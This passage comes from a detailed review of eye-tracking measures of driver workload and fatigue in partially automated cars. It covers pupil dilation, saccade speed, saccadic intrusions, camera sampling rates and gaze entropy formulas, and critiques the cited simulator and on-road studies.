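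The researchers also estimate that 90% of people would show wider pupils under load. In their sample, only three of the 38 drivers had slightly narrower ones. Their model estimates both the average effect and how much it varies between drivers. If that variation follows a bell curve, its standard deviation must be about 0.22 mm for 90% of drivers to show an increase. On the same curve, about a fifth of drivers would show an increase of less than 0.1 mm or none at all. A small change in light could easily mask an increase of that size.

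The figure of 90% depends on comparing each driver with the same driver at rest. Judging by the uncertainty in the average, usual pupil size varies between drivers with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 mm, about twice the effect of the task. An alarm set halfway between the two averages, at 3.98 mm, would go off for about 60% of the drivers doing the task, but also for about 40% of those who were only watching the road. A usable system would first have to measure each driver's normal diameter when the driver was known not to be under load.

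The measure is also slow, because each value is an average over two minutes. It might detect a long phone call, but it would be little help in assessing a driver who had just received bad news after being calm for most of the two minutes.

Part of the increase may have come from where the drivers looked. In the ten seconds before a routine request, the standard deviation of their vertical gaze angle was about 2.4 degrees with the task and 3.4 degrees without it, so they were probably looking down at the dashboard less. Pupils narrow when people focus on something close, so fewer glances at the dashboard would leave the average pupil wider even if mental effort had no effect. This probably cannot explain the whole 0.285 mm increase, since similar widening occurs when people stare at a fixed cross.

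The two drives also differed in more than memory load, because drivers heard digits and spoke aloud in only one of them. This hardly matters to a carmaker interested in phone calls, which also involve listening and speaking. Goodridge and colleagues cite studies of manual driving in which drivers' pupils also widened during conversation tasks, when pedestrians appeared unexpectedly, and when drivers overtook a convoy of trucks.

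An early preprint of the pupil paper, *Adaptive Gain Theory Predicts Phasic Pupillary Dilations During Non-Critical Transitions of Control*, found no correlation between drivers' ratings of their own load and either the mean or the standard deviation of their pupil diameter. The published paper does not repeat this analysis. The result does not contradict the average effect, because pupil size and ratings can both rise in nearly everyone even if the drivers whose pupils widen most are not those whose ratings rise most. People also use rating scales differently, and each driver gave only one set of ratings per drive. With 38 drivers, a modest correlation could easily go undetected. Still, these data do not show that a driver whose pupils widen twice as much is working twice as hard.

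### Why the variability of pupil size is harder to interpret

Mean pupil size doesn't show how much the pupil fluctuates. A pupil that alternates between 3.9 and 4.1 mm has the same mean, 4.0 mm, as one that alternates between 3.7 and 4.3 mm, but the standard deviation is 0.1 mm in the first case and 0.3 mm in the second. Some researchers use the standard deviation to look for rapid changes in load that the mean would miss.

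In the Leeds hands-off experiment, the standard deviation of pupil size rose from 0.196 mm without the 2-back task to 0.236 mm with it. Goodridge and colleagues expect it to rise in only 82% of drivers, and they conclude that mean pupil size is a more reliable sign of load.

An earlier experiment in the same simulator, with different drivers, seems to support using the standard deviation instead. In *Using pupillometry and gaze-based metrics for understanding drivers' mental workload*, Radhakrishnan, Louw and colleagues (2023) assigned 16 people to supervise Level 2 automation and another 16 to use Level 3 automation while playing a game on a touchscreen. They analysed data from 13 people in each group. The drives were on a simulated urban road at 40 mph, with a car ahead during most of the automated and manual driving. The automation followed that car at a gap of 0.5 or 1.5 seconds.

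For the Level 2 group, the researchers compared periods of about four minutes in which the automation followed the car ahead with similar periods in which the driver did. They used an F-test, in which a larger F means a clearer difference between conditions relative to the remaining variation. Mean pupil diameter did not differ significantly (F = 3.01, p = 0.108), but the standard deviation of pupil diameter was much higher with automation (F = 59.09, p < 0.001). The drivers rated their workload about the same in both modes.

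These F values also indicate how large the differences were. When the same people experience two conditions, dividing F by the number of people and taking the square root gives the average difference in units of the standard deviation of the individual differences. This is √(3.01/13), or 0.48, for the mean diameter and √(59.09/13), or 2.13, for the standard deviation of diameter. The effect on the standard deviation is so large that nearly every driver should show it. The effect on the mean is moderate, and an experiment with 13 people would miss a true effect of that size more often than not. The result for the mean is therefore not proof that automation leaves average pupil size unchanged.

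The two Leeds experiments' findings on the standard deviation can both be right because the experiments made different comparisons. Goodridge and colleagues added a mental task while the automation stayed on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues varied whether the person or the automation was driving, and gave the Level 2 group no added mental task.

When steering themselves, the drivers in the earlier experiment looked mostly at the centre of the road. With automation on, their gaze spread more widely, probably including the dashboard and the right mirror, so their pupils may have had to adjust more often to near and far objects. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the larger fluctuations in pupil size came from changes in workload, gaze movement, or both. They think light is an unlikely cause because the lighting was similar in the two modes. But looking from a bright road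 to a darker dashboard changes the light reaching the eye even when the simulator's lighting stays the same.

Gaze might also explain why the 2-back task affected the standard deviation less consistently. The task could make the pupil fluctuate more, but it also narrows the driver's gaze, which would reduce the fluctuation. The net effect might then differ between drivers. Neither paper tests this, but it suggests that a monitoring system should account for where the driver has been looking before treating an unsteady pupil as a sign of load.

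### What happens to the pupil around a takeover

In the earlier Leeds experiment, the automation issued a takeover request when the lane markings faded. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the ten seconds before the request, the time between the request and the driver taking control, and the ten seconds after that. In the Level 2 group, mean pupil diameter rose from the first period to the second and stayed higher in the third, regardless of the gap the automation had kept. It peaked about 15 seconds after the drivers took over.

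The drivers' pupils were probably not just reacting to the sound of the request, because that kind of dilation fades within a couple of seconds and the peak came later. The late peak also complicates the comparison between automated and manual driving. The manual period began ten seconds after the takeover, so its first part may still have included dilation from the takeover, which would have raised the manual average.

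Drivers' pupils were wider during takeovers with a car 0.5 seconds ahead than with no car ahead, and drivers rated the takeovers with a car as more demanding. The effect on pupil size was only just significant (p = 0.046) with the Level 2 and Level 3 groups combined, and the car made no clear difference in the Level 2 group alone. During the takeover, drivers who had been playing the touchscreen game had pupils about the same size as those who had been supervising. Their pupil size during the game is unknown because the camera could not see their eyes when they looked down at the screen.

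In the hands-off experiment, Goodridge and colleagues averaged pupil diameter over the 11 seconds after each request. The table compares these values with those for the two minutes of supervising.

| Situation | Without 2-back (mm) | With 2-back (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising, no car ahead | 3.833 | 4.118 |
| Routine takeover | 3.857 | 4.141 |
| Car ahead brakes, 5-second budget | 3.932 | 4.146 |
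| Car ahead brakes, 3-second budget | 3.923 | 4.140 |

In the drives without the 2-back task, pupils were about 0.07 mm wider when the car ahead braked than in a routine takeover. Goodridge and colleagues take this as a sign of greater effort in more critical events. But pupils were no wider with a time budget of 3 seconds than with 5 seconds, so pupil size varied with whether the car ahead braked but not with how urgent the braking was. Drivers also mostly pressed a button on the wheel in routine takeovers and a pedal when the car ahead braked. After a routine request they moved their gaze up and down more, probably to check the dashboard. Looking more at the nearby dashboard would narrow the pupils, which could explain part of such a small difference.

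The researchers cannot say how much of the pupil widening came from mental effort and how much from bodily alarm at a possible crash. They note that it appeared several seconds after the takeover, which fits the effort of returning to driving better than it fits a reflex. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a similar delay.

With the 2-back task, braking made no difference to pupil size. Goodridge and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which the task has already widened the pupils so much that they can widen little further. Human pupils can open well beyond 4.1 mm in dim light, so they had not reached their physical limit. Any ceiling would have to be a limit on how much arousal can widen the pupils in the simulator's daylight.

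The task stopped when the takeover request sounded, but the right-hand column shows that in routine takeovers, pupils were still about 0.28 mm wider over the next 11 seconds than in the drive without the task. Pupils may take a long time to recover, people may have kept thinking about the digits, or the whole 2-back drive may have left them more aroused, whatever they were doing at a given moment. In each case, a wide pupil would be a poor guide to whether the driver was still busy. If the woman in the opening example dropped her call as soon as the tone sounded, a camera might still register her as loaded for some time.

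### A wide pupil responds less to the takeover request

A monitoring system could also look for the phasic dilation just after the request, as a sign that the driver has noticed it. Goodridge and colleagues measured this dilation by comparing the average pupil diameter from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds after the request with a baseline averaged over the half second before it.

The response depended strongly on the baseline. For a routine takeover without the 2-back task, their fitted line is approximately

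change in diameter = 1.359 − 0.352 × baseline,

with both diameters in millimetres. A pupil that starts at 3.5 mm would widen by about 0.13 mm, and one that starts at 4.2 mm would narrow by about 0.12 mm. At the average supervising diameter of 3.83 mm, the predicted change is close to zero.

Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. Pupil size fluctuates constantly, so a pupil that is unusually wide at one moment will probably be narrower a second later, whether or not a tone sounds. To correct for this, the researchers measured how much pupils of each size changed while drivers were supervising and no request came, then subtracted that expected change from the response to each real request. Across the conditions, the correction weakened the slope from −0.325 to −0.266, so the artefact explains less than a fifth of the original slope.

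This makes a weak response ambiguous for a monitoring system. A driver on the phone might show little dilation because she has not taken in the request or because her pupils were already wide. Goodridge and colleagues therefore recommend that software account for baseline pupil size when interpreting the response.

The researchers relate the pattern to adaptive gain theory, which describes how the locus coeruleus, a cluster of brain cells, controls attention. According to the theory, these cells respond most strongly to important events when their background activity is moderate, and more weakly when it is very low or very high. The Leeds result fits the prediction for high activity, since larger baselines went with smaller responses. But the researchers modelled the relation as a straight line, so they could not have detected weaker responses at the lowest baselines.

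The claims about adaptive gain theory have become more modest with each version of the paper. The first preprint's title stated that the theory predicted the dilations. The second preprint, *Applying Adaptive Gain Theory to Pupillary Dynamics During Hands-Off L2 Driving*, reported partial support. The published paper leaves the theory out of its title and says only that the data are consistent with it. That reading seems right, because pupil measurements from a camera cannot show what the locus coeruleus is doing.

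### Does automation itself change pupil size?

If supervising a car takes much less mental effort than driving it, pupils should be smaller when the automation is on. *Effects of Road Geometry and Driving Automation on Pupil Diameter* (Bosurgi, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator. Its 39 drivers covered the same rural road twice, first driving manually throughout and then with the automation taking over for the middle of three sections.

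Pupil diameter differed between easy and sharp curves and between sections of the road. It did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving, even when the same section was compared in both modes. The researchers conclude that steady supervised automation has no robust effect on pupil size. This null result is more informative than the one from the study with 13 drivers, because the sample was three times as large and the pupils did respond to the road. However, everyone drove the road manually first. By the second run they knew the road and may have been more relaxed or more tired, which could have hidden an effect of automation.

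Two 2022 simulator studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave slightly different results. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) summarises both. The larger study split 58 people into manual and Level 2 groups and compared them over an hour of driving. The right pupil was smaller with automation, but the left pupil showed no overall difference. A healthy person's two pupils change size almost together, so this looks like a borderline effect that reached significance in only one eye. Both pupils were smaller with automation during the first ten minutes, which might mean that automation reduced load at first and that the difference then faded. The smaller study, with only eight drivers, found no difference in pupil size, although the drivers rated manual driving as more demanding.

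The lack of an effect on pupil size may mean that load differs little between manual driving and Level 2 automation. In a meta-analysis, Vasta and Biondi pooled the results of 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. The measures of load included questionnaires, detection response tasks, heart activity, brain activity and pupil size. Overall, Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in load between the two modes.

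The results behind that average differ sharply. Banks and Stanton found higher workload ratings with automation in an on-road study of 32 people, while other teams found lower ones. In an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues, 16 drivers rated their load lower with automation but responded more slowly on the detection response task, which suggests a higher load. Supervision may be restful for some people and tiring for others, depending on the road and how much they trust the car, and these opposite effects could produce an average near zero.

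The meta-analysis also left out experiments that gave drivers an extra task only when the automation was on. This makes the comparison between the two modes fair, but it excludes something that happens in ordinary driving. Vasta and Biondi found that people were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities when the automation was engaged. A Level 2 driver's load may therefore depend less on the automation than on what the driver chooses to do while it is on. If automation by itself barely changes pupil size, monitoring software may not need a separate baseline for each mode. A lasting change in pupil size would more likely have another cause, though that could still be a curve in the road or a passing cloud.

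### A test on a real motorway

Biondi and Jajo, in *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*, measured the pupil size of 30 volunteers, with an average age of 22, as they drove a 2022 Tesla Model 3 along Highway 401 in Ontario. They drove manually for about 40 minutes and for another 40 minutes with Autopilot steering and controlling speed. They did a detection response task during both drives.

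The researchers discarded pupil readings below 2 mm and above 9 mm, about 3% of the total, and expressed the rest relative to a baseline recording of the same person. They then calculated a Bayes factor, which is how likely the data are if pupil size differs between manual and automated driving, divided by how likely they are if it doesn't. The result was 0.55, so the data were about 1.8 times (1/0.55) as likely if there was no difference.

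Biondi and Jajo report this as no difference in pupil size, but the evidence is weak. Elsewhere they describe a nearly identical Bayes factor of 0.52, for accuracy on the detection response task, as "anecdotal" support for no difference. The evidence for no difference in heart rate was much stronger, with a Bayes factor of 0.12. Vasta and Biondi's table of studies lists detection-task and glance results for the 2024 journal version of the Tesla study but no pupil measure, so the pupil result was probably never central to the study.

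Daylight may be one reason the result is so unclear. The researchers describe no correction for changes in light, and the two drives ran in opposite directions along the same motorway, so the sun would have struck the drivers' eyes from different angles. With Autopilot on, the time drivers spent looking away from the road ahead also doubled from about 100 to 200 seconds, and much of the increase went to the touchscreen. Any difference in pupil size could have come from those glances, and finding no difference could mean that the effects of glances, light and load partly cancelled out.

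In a related road study, *The distraction potential of driving a partially automated vehicle*, Biondi, Sahoo and Jajo (2025) compared manual and partially automated driving before, during and after a construction zone. They also found no difference in cognitive load between the two modes, or between the three stretches of road, but the study adds no pupil evidence. It may share some of its drives with the Tesla study, whose participants also passed through a construction zone. One Tesla driver complained of feeling unsafe there because the car had failed to recognise the lane and the automation would not switch back on. A driver in that position might well have had wide pupils, but an average over 40 minutes would barely have shown it.

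## What does the speed of rapid eye movements show about a driver?

Saccades, the rapid jumps between fixations, probably slow down as a driver tires. The effect of cognitive load is much less clear, because one group of researchers found slightly slower saccades under load and another found slightly faster ones. Saccade speed appeals to carmakers because people cannot choose how fast their eyes jump, and because light does not directly control it, whereas light does directly control pupil size. But the reported changes are only a few per cent, and most cameras record too few images a second to measure them easily.

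### Larger saccades are faster

People make about three saccades, or rapid eye movements, a second. In each one the eye accelerates, reaches a peak speed and slows to a stop. A saccade's size is the angle through which the eye turns. Larger saccades reach higher peak speeds, a relationship that Bahill, Clark and Stark named the main sequence in 1975, borrowing the term from astronomy.

Among small saccades, peak speed rises almost in proportion to size. Among large ones it levels off, at about 500 to 600 degrees a second according to *Saccadic inhibition in a guided saccade task*. A common formula for this curve is

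peak speed = Vmax × (1 − e^(−A/c)),

where A is the size of the saccade, Vmax is the speed at which the curve levels off, and c determines how quickly it gets there. Bieg, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Looking for Discriminating Is Different from Looking for Looking's Sake*, explain that c is the size at which a saccade reaches 63% of Vmax.

If a driver's Vmax is 500 degrees a second and c is 5 degrees, a 10-degree saccade peaks at about 432 degrees a second and a 5-degree saccade at about 316. So if a phone call shrinks her saccades from 10 to 5 degrees, their peak speed falls by 27%, even though her brain is driving her eyes in the same way as before. Even shrinking a saccade from 5 to 4.8 degrees lowers its peak speed by about 7 degrees a second, which is as large as some of the load effects that researchers have reported.

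Saccades get larger or smaller depending on the driver's state. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, links high load to smaller saccades, but sleep loss and long drives to larger ones. In a simulator study, *From Raw Gaze to Meaningful Features* (2025), saccades were larger during ordinary driving and driving in fog than in a baseline condition, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Peak speed hardly differed, with an effect size of 0.11 on a scale where 0 means complete overlap. At that effect size, a randomly chosen value from one condition would exceed one from the other only about 56% of the time.

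### Comparing saccades of equal size

The solution is to compare saccades of the same size. Some researchers sort them into bins, such as 4 to 6 degrees and 6 to 8 degrees, and compare speeds within each bin. Others include size in a statistical model. A third method expresses each saccade's peak speed as a percentage of the peak expected for its size. For example, a 5-degree saccade that peaks at 300 degrees a second scores 95% if the expected peak is 316.

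Grouping saccades into bins by size only partly removes the effect of size on speed. On the curve above, peak speed rises from about 275 degrees a second for a 4-degree saccade to about 349 for a 6-degree one. If load makes saccades slightly smaller within a 4-to-6-degree bin, their average peak speed will still fall.

The percentage method needs a reliable curve, but researchers have not agreed on a formula for it, as Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal*. Gibaldi and Sabatini (2020) compared nine formulas in *The saccade main sequence revised*, using recordings from nine people. The exponential formula given above fitted the data closely, but its constants varied a good deal between samples of saccades. A simpler formula, in which speed rises with the square root of size, gave stable results with about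 50 saccades.

The curve also differs greatly between people. The nine participants made saccades of similar average size, between 9 and 10 degrees, but their average peak speeds ranged from 160 to 414 degrees a second. As with pupil size, a carmaker would have to compare each driver with that driver's own normal value, which also varies. Gibaldi and Sabatini tested everyone on two days, at about the same hour of the morning, and people's speed constants changed by about 4% on average. The error in a week-old baseline could therefore be larger than the effect of a hard mental task.

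### Does load slow saccades or speed them up?

Di Stasi, Renner and colleagues (2010), in *Saccadic peak velocity sensitivity to variations in mental workload*, had 18 students drive manually through a simulated city in three ten-minute blocks. The first block had no other traffic. The medium block added red squares and rectangles that appeared ahead of the car, and drivers pressed a different button for each shape. The hardest block added heavy traffic, with about 500 cars nearby. The researchers sorted saccades into nine bins by size. Di Stasi's doctoral thesis, *Carga mental en HMI (interacción hombre-máquina)* (2011), includes the full study and gives these averages.

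| Block | Workload rating (0–100) | Driving speed (km/h) | Peak saccade speed (degrees a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 29 | 48 | 265 |
| Empty road, shapes | 37 | 45 | 252 |
| Heavy traffic, shapes | 45 | 35 | 258 |

The study's main result is that saccades were 7.2 degrees a second, or about 3%, slower in the hardest block than in the easiest. But they were slowest in the medium block, so their speed did not fall steadily as load rose. Di Stasi and colleagues suggest that responding to the shapes had already used up the drivers' visual capacity, so the traffic could not slow their saccades further.

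The order of the blocks could also explain the result, because everyone drove on the empty road first. The researchers varied the order of the other two blocks and found no difference in saccade speed between the second block and the third, so they concluded that fatigue was not responsible. But saccade speed could still have changed between the first block and the second, for example if drivers were most alert when they started. Order could not have biased the comparison between the two later blocks in the same way. Saccades were about 6 degrees a second faster in the harder of those two, but the difference was not statistically significant.

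Savage, Potter and Tatler (2013), in *Does preoccupation impair hazard perception?*, found that mental load raised the peak speed of saccades. Their 17 participants watched 20 clips from a British hazard perception test, with or without a puzzle to solve in their heads. The puzzle also made them slower to respond to hazards and more likely to report hazards that weren't there.

A second experiment controlled the load more closely. Savage, Potter and Tatler, in *The effects of cognitive distraction on behavioural, oculomotor and electrophysiological metrics*, had 17 people watch 30-second clips. Before each clip, people heard either ten words to remember or an easy question, such as what a country's capital is, and they answered after the clip. Saccades peaked at an average of 189 degrees a second while people held the easy answer in mind and 195 while they remembered the words, an increase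 of about 3%. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for saccade size, which barely differed between the two conditions.

The experiment switched at random between the two conditions from clip to clip, so fatigue could not have consistently affected one more than the other. This makes it better evidence about short periods of load than the 2010 driving study. However, instead of driving, the participants sat with their heads on a chin rest and pressed a button when they saw a hazard.

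Remembering the words did not delay these responses, and nobody missed a hazard in either condition. Savage and colleagues think saccade speed might therefore reveal distraction before it affects driving. But an alarm based on saccade speed might equally go off for drivers who are coping well.

The disagreement between the two groups is easy to miss because Savage and colleagues cite the 2010 driving study as supporting their own result, although its saccades changed speed in the opposite direction. Savage's doctoral thesis, *Oculomotor and electrophysiological markers of cognitive distraction* (2015), suggests that peak speed may be a reliable sign of a secondary mental task whatever the main task is, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the driving result.

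### Why the results might disagree

One possible explanation is that mental effort speeds up saccades by raising arousal, while fatigue slows them by lowering it. In Savage and colleagues' data, saccades were faster under load but slowed as the session went on. The 2010 driving result would fit this explanation if the drivers had become less alert after the first ten minutes. That is plausible but untested, because no driver did the easy block last.

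The purpose of a saccade also affects its speed. Bieg and colleagues had people look at a small square that appeared to one side, either to identify which edge had a gap or just to look at it as quickly as possible. Saccades of the same size were 8 to 17 degrees a second faster when people had to identify the gap. This difference is at least as large as those in the load experiments. A change in traffic that gives the driver more things to identify could therefore change saccade speed without any general change in mental load. However, this effect alone would have made the 2010 drivers' saccades faster when they had shapes to identify, and their saccades were slower.

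Direction could also affect average saccade speed, since horizontal saccades are usually faster than vertical or diagonal ones. When Gibaldi and Sabatini's participants looked freely at pictures, their average speed constant was about 7% lower for saccades in all directions than for horizontal ones alone. Neither the 2010 driving study nor Savage's second experiment describes a correction for direction. If a task made people glance down less often, their average saccade speed could rise even if saccades in each direction were no faster.

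Saccades that coincide with a blink are slower, so more frequent blinking would tend to lower saccade speed. Savage's participants blinked more under load, yet their saccades were faster, so blinks cannot explain the increase.

One or both effects may also be partly chance. Each experiment had only 17 or 18 people, and changes of about 3% are small compared with the variation between saccades. In Savage's second experiment, peak speed had a standard deviation of about 115 degrees a second. If accounting for saccade size removed 90% of the variance, which is within the range that Gibaldi and Sabatini's square-root formula achieved, the standard deviation would still be about 36. To detect a change of 6 degrees a second at three times its standard error, software would need roughly 660 saccades with load and 660 without. At three saccades a second, collecting them would take nearly four minutes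 in each condition. Like average pupil size, this measure would be too slow to assess a driver in the seconds before a takeover.

### Slower saccades after two hours of driving

The evidence on fatigue is more consistent. In *Towards a driver fatigue test based on the saccadic main sequence*, Di Stasi, Renner and colleagues (2012) tested ten people before and after two hours of manual driving on a monotonous simulated route, and again after a 15-minute rest. In each test, people moved their eyes from a cross to a red dot 336 times, over distances of up to 20 degrees.

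According to a manuscript of the study in Di Stasi's thesis, the average peak speed of saccades fell about 8% after the drive, from 388 to 357 degrees a second. The fall was clear for saccades larger than 7.5 degrees. Sleepiness ratings rose from 2.2 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while mental workload ratings stayed about the same, so the slowing seems to reflect fatigue more than load. Seven of the ten people showed this pattern.

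After the rest, people said they felt less sleepy, but their saccades were no faster, at 356 degrees a second. Di Stasi and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers misjudge how well they have recovered. Repeating the test could also have kept the saccades slow. By the third test, people had made the same kind of movement about a thousand times, and in Bieg and colleagues' experiment, saccades slowed over the session when people only had to look at a target, a task much like this one. The study had no control group that did the tests without driving, which would have shown how much of the slowing came from repetition.

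Recordings from the drive itself give some support for a fatigue effect. Peak saccade speed averaged about 363 degrees a second in the first 20 minutes and 347 in the last 20, a fall of 4%. *Microsaccades in Applied Environments* likewise reports that both ordinary saccades and microsaccades, the tiny jumps the eye makes during a fixation, slow with driving time. Di Stasi's thesis describes an exception, in which Schleicher and colleagues had people drive a monotonous route for two hours and found that saccade duration changed with sleepiness but speed did not.

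When rapid eye movements slow down, the cause is probably in the brain rather than in tired eye muscles. *Oculomotor Fatigue and Neuropsychological Assessments mirror Multiple Sclerosis Fatigue* traces this kind of slowing to the brainstem and the areas that send signals to it.

Raw speed might not show a real fatigue effect if tired drivers also make larger saccades. On the example curve, an 8% slowing lowers the peak speed of a 5-degree saccade from 316 to 291 degrees a second. If the driver's saccades also grew to about 5.8 degrees, their peak speed would return to 316, and the software would detect no change.

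### Little to go on for automated driving

All of these experiments involved manual driving, watching films or looking at targets on a screen. Published measurements of saccade speed during Level 2 or Level 3 driving are hard to find and may not exist. Researchers who study automated driving usually report where drivers look. For example, *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) describes a Level 3 simulator experiment in which drivers did memory tasks on a tablet. It reports that their gaze spread less widely during the harder task, but the eye measures it discusses do not include saccade speed.

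The results from manual driving may not apply to automated driving. A person who is steering looks at the road to decide where to go, while a person supervising the car may be checking it or just looking around, and Bieg and colleagues' results suggest that such differences in purpose can change saccade speed. In Level 3, the driver may be reading or playing a game, so saccades would partly reflect the layout of the screen. The fatigue findings seem more promising to test in Level 2 cars, because drivers must supervise these cars for long, monotonous periods. But if effort does speed up saccades, a tired driver's saccades might be nearly normal in speed during a phone call.

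### How many images a second?

A 5-degree saccade lasts about 32 milliseconds. The driver-facing camera in the Leeds hands-off experiment took 60 images a second, or one every 16.7 milliseconds, so it would take about two during such a movement.

The usual way to calculate speed is to divide the distance between two successive eye positions by the time between them. This gives the average speed over that interval, which is lower than the peak. A 5-degree saccade lasting 32 milliseconds has an average speed of 156 degrees a second and a peak of about 312, twice the average. If a camera takes an image every 16.7 milliseconds and one image falls halfway through the saccade, 2.5 degrees of the movement fall on each side, and the highest speed it records is 150 degrees a second. With the best timing, about 4.2 degrees fall between two images, and it records about 250. The same saccade can therefore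 give readings 100 degrees a second apart, depending only on when the camera takes its images. Averaging many saccades would even out these differences, but it would take longer and the result would still be too low.

Laboratory eye trackers record from 30 to 2,000 samples a second, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*. Di Stasi and colleagues used 500 samples a second in both driving studies, and Savage's second experiment used 1,000. *Large eye–head gaze shifts measured with a wearable eye tracker* recommends at least 150, while *Classification of short and long term mild traumatic brain injury* describes 240 as the generally accepted minimum. The tracker in the brain injury study recorded 133 samples a second, which is partly why the study did not rely on peak speed alone.

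Curve fitting can recover some of the lost information. Gibaldi and Sabatini fit an S-shaped curve to the eye's position over time and take its steepest slope as the peak speed. Samples from the fixations before and after the saccade give the eye's start and end positions, so the few samples in between are needed only to estimate when the eye moved and how fast.

To test the method, they recorded saccades at 250 samples a second and then discarded samples to imitate slower cameras. The simple calculation underestimated peak speed at 125 samples a second. With curve fitting, the median speed did not differ significantly from the original down to about 50 samples a second. At 62.5 samples a second, the fitted speeds of individual saccades still matched the originals (R² = 0.98), which implies a typical error of roughly 20 degrees a second. This error is several times the effect of load in Savage's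 second experiment, but software could reduce it by averaging across saccades.

Laborde and colleagues conclude that such methods allow accurate speed estimates from cheap, slow eye trackers. That may be true in a laboratory. Gibaldi and Sabatini's participants wore the tracker on their heads and sat in a dark room, biting on a bar to keep their heads still. Besides having a limited frame rate, a dashboard camera would have to measure the same small movements from farther away while the driver's head moved.

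### Small jumps away from the point of gaze

Measuring saccadic intrusions could avoid some of these problems. An intrusion is a small, involuntary jump of the eye away from the point a person is looking at, usually followed by a return within a few hundred milliseconds. Software would need to detect the jump and measure how long the eye stayed away, but it would not need the exact peak speed.

Tokuda (2009), in *An investigation into the relationship between saccadic intrusions and mental workload*, tested whether saccadic intrusions increase with load. In the laboratory, 37 people did spoken memory tasks of varying difficulty while looking at a screen with their chins on a rest. Tokuda's software combined the size and duration of the intrusions in each one-minute trial into a single score. Across each person's 12 trials, the score's correlation with load averaged 0.45, compared with 0.57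 for pupil diameter.

Intrusions therefore followed load less closely than pupil size did, at least in steady light. A later conference abstract, *Quantifying Driver's Mental Workload Using Saccadic Eye Movements* (Tokuda, Obinata and colleagues, 2011), says that intrusions seem to be the better measure, but it gives no figures that would explain the change.

Tokuda expects intrusions to remain useful when the light changes, since light does not directly cause them. This prediction is reasonable, but it is not a result of the dissertation. Driving would also make intrusions harder to identify. Tokuda used a chin rest and simple visual tasks to exclude most other kinds of eye movement. Drivers turn their heads, follow moving cars with their eyes and glance at signs, and software could mistake a quick look away and back for an intrusion.

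## How is gaze entropy calculated?

To calculate gaze entropy, software divides the driver's view into areas, counts how often the driver looks at each area and how often their gaze moves between areas, and puts the proportions into two formulas from information theory. The result depends heavily on how researchers divide the view, what they count as a look and how long they record. Depending on the grid, the same eye movements can score 0 or 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

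### From camera images to a list of places

In *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*, Arutyunova, Burashnikov and colleagues (2025) recorded 380 people driving manually in a simulator and another 241 driving on city streets. Two cameras tracked each driver's head and eyes 60 times a second. For each measurement, software calculated the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point where the driver's line of gaze met an imaginary plane 112 cm in front of the head.

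The software then grouped these points into fixations, counting one fixation when the gaze direction changed by less than 1 degree from one measurement to the next for at least six measurements (100 milliseconds). It divided the surface into cells of 30 × 30 pixels and recorded which cell each fixation landed in. A few seconds of driving became a list such as cell 41, cell 41, cell 42, cell 17.

Other researchers use named regions, such as the road ahead, the left mirror and the dashboard. Either way, the formulas use only the list of places, not how far apart they are or what the driver saw there.

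### Stationary gaze entropy

Stationary gaze entropy, Hs, applies a formula that Claude Shannon published in 1948:

Hs = −Σ p(i) log2 p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of fixations that landed in place i, and Σ means the sum over all places. The term log2 p(i) is the power of 2 that gives p(i), so log2 0.25 is −2. Logarithms of shares below 1 are negative, and the minus sign makes the total positive. A place without fixations adds nothing. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

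Suppose 50% of a driver's fixations land on the road, 20% on each of two mirrors and 10% on the dashboard. These regions contribute 0.500, 0.464, 0.464 and 0.332 bits, which add up to a gaze entropy of 1.76 bits. If 85% of her fixations then land on the road and 5% on each of the other three regions, her gaze entropy falls to 0.85 bits.

Entropy is highest when every region gets an equal share of fixations, and for n regions this maximum is log2 n. Researchers often divide entropy by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. With four regions the maximum is 2 bits, so the two scores are 0.88 and 0.42. The score doesn't depend on which region got the largest share, so a driver who put 85% of her fixations on the dashboard would also score 0.42.

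### Gaze transition entropy

Gaze transition entropy, Ht, takes the order of the fixations into account:

Ht = −Σi p(i) Σj p(j|i) log2 p(j|i)

The new term, p(j|i), is the probability that the next fixation lands in place j when the present one is in place i. Software estimates it by dividing the number of moves from i to j by the number of all moves out of i. The inner sum, over j, gives the uncertainty about where the eyes will go from place i. The outer sum averages this uncertainty over all the starting places, giving more weight to those that the driver looks at more often. (Notation varies, and Goodridge and colleagues write the same probability as p(i|j).)

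Two drivers who look equally often at the road, the mirror and the dashboard can have different transition entropies. If the first always goes from road to mirror to dashboard and back to the road, his current fixation determines the next, so his transition entropy is 0 bits. If the second chooses with equal probability between the two places she is not looking at, hers is 1 bit. Both have a stationary entropy of log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, because they spread their fixations equally across the three places.

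Stationary and transition entropy can therefore move in opposite directions. In Arutyunova and colleagues' study, for example, drivers with more years of experience tended to have lower stationary entropy but higher transition entropy, both in the simulator and on the road. The relation was weak. In Yerevan, one of the two cities, the correlation between experience and transition entropy was 0.17, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in transition entropy between drivers.

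Researchers also calculate transition entropy in different ways. Goodridge and colleagues divide it by log2 of the number of cells. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides it by log2 of one fewer than the number of regions, because a gaze that leaves one region can only move to one of the others. *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* (2026), which is about conversation, not driving, uses the probability of each ordered pair of places instead of p(j|i). In a long recording, that version equals the sum of the stationary and transition entropies. The table applies all three methods to the two imaginary drivers.

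| Measure | Fixed cycle | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary entropy (bits) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Transition entropy (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Transition entropy divided by log2 3 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Transition entropy divided by log2 2 | 0 | 1 |
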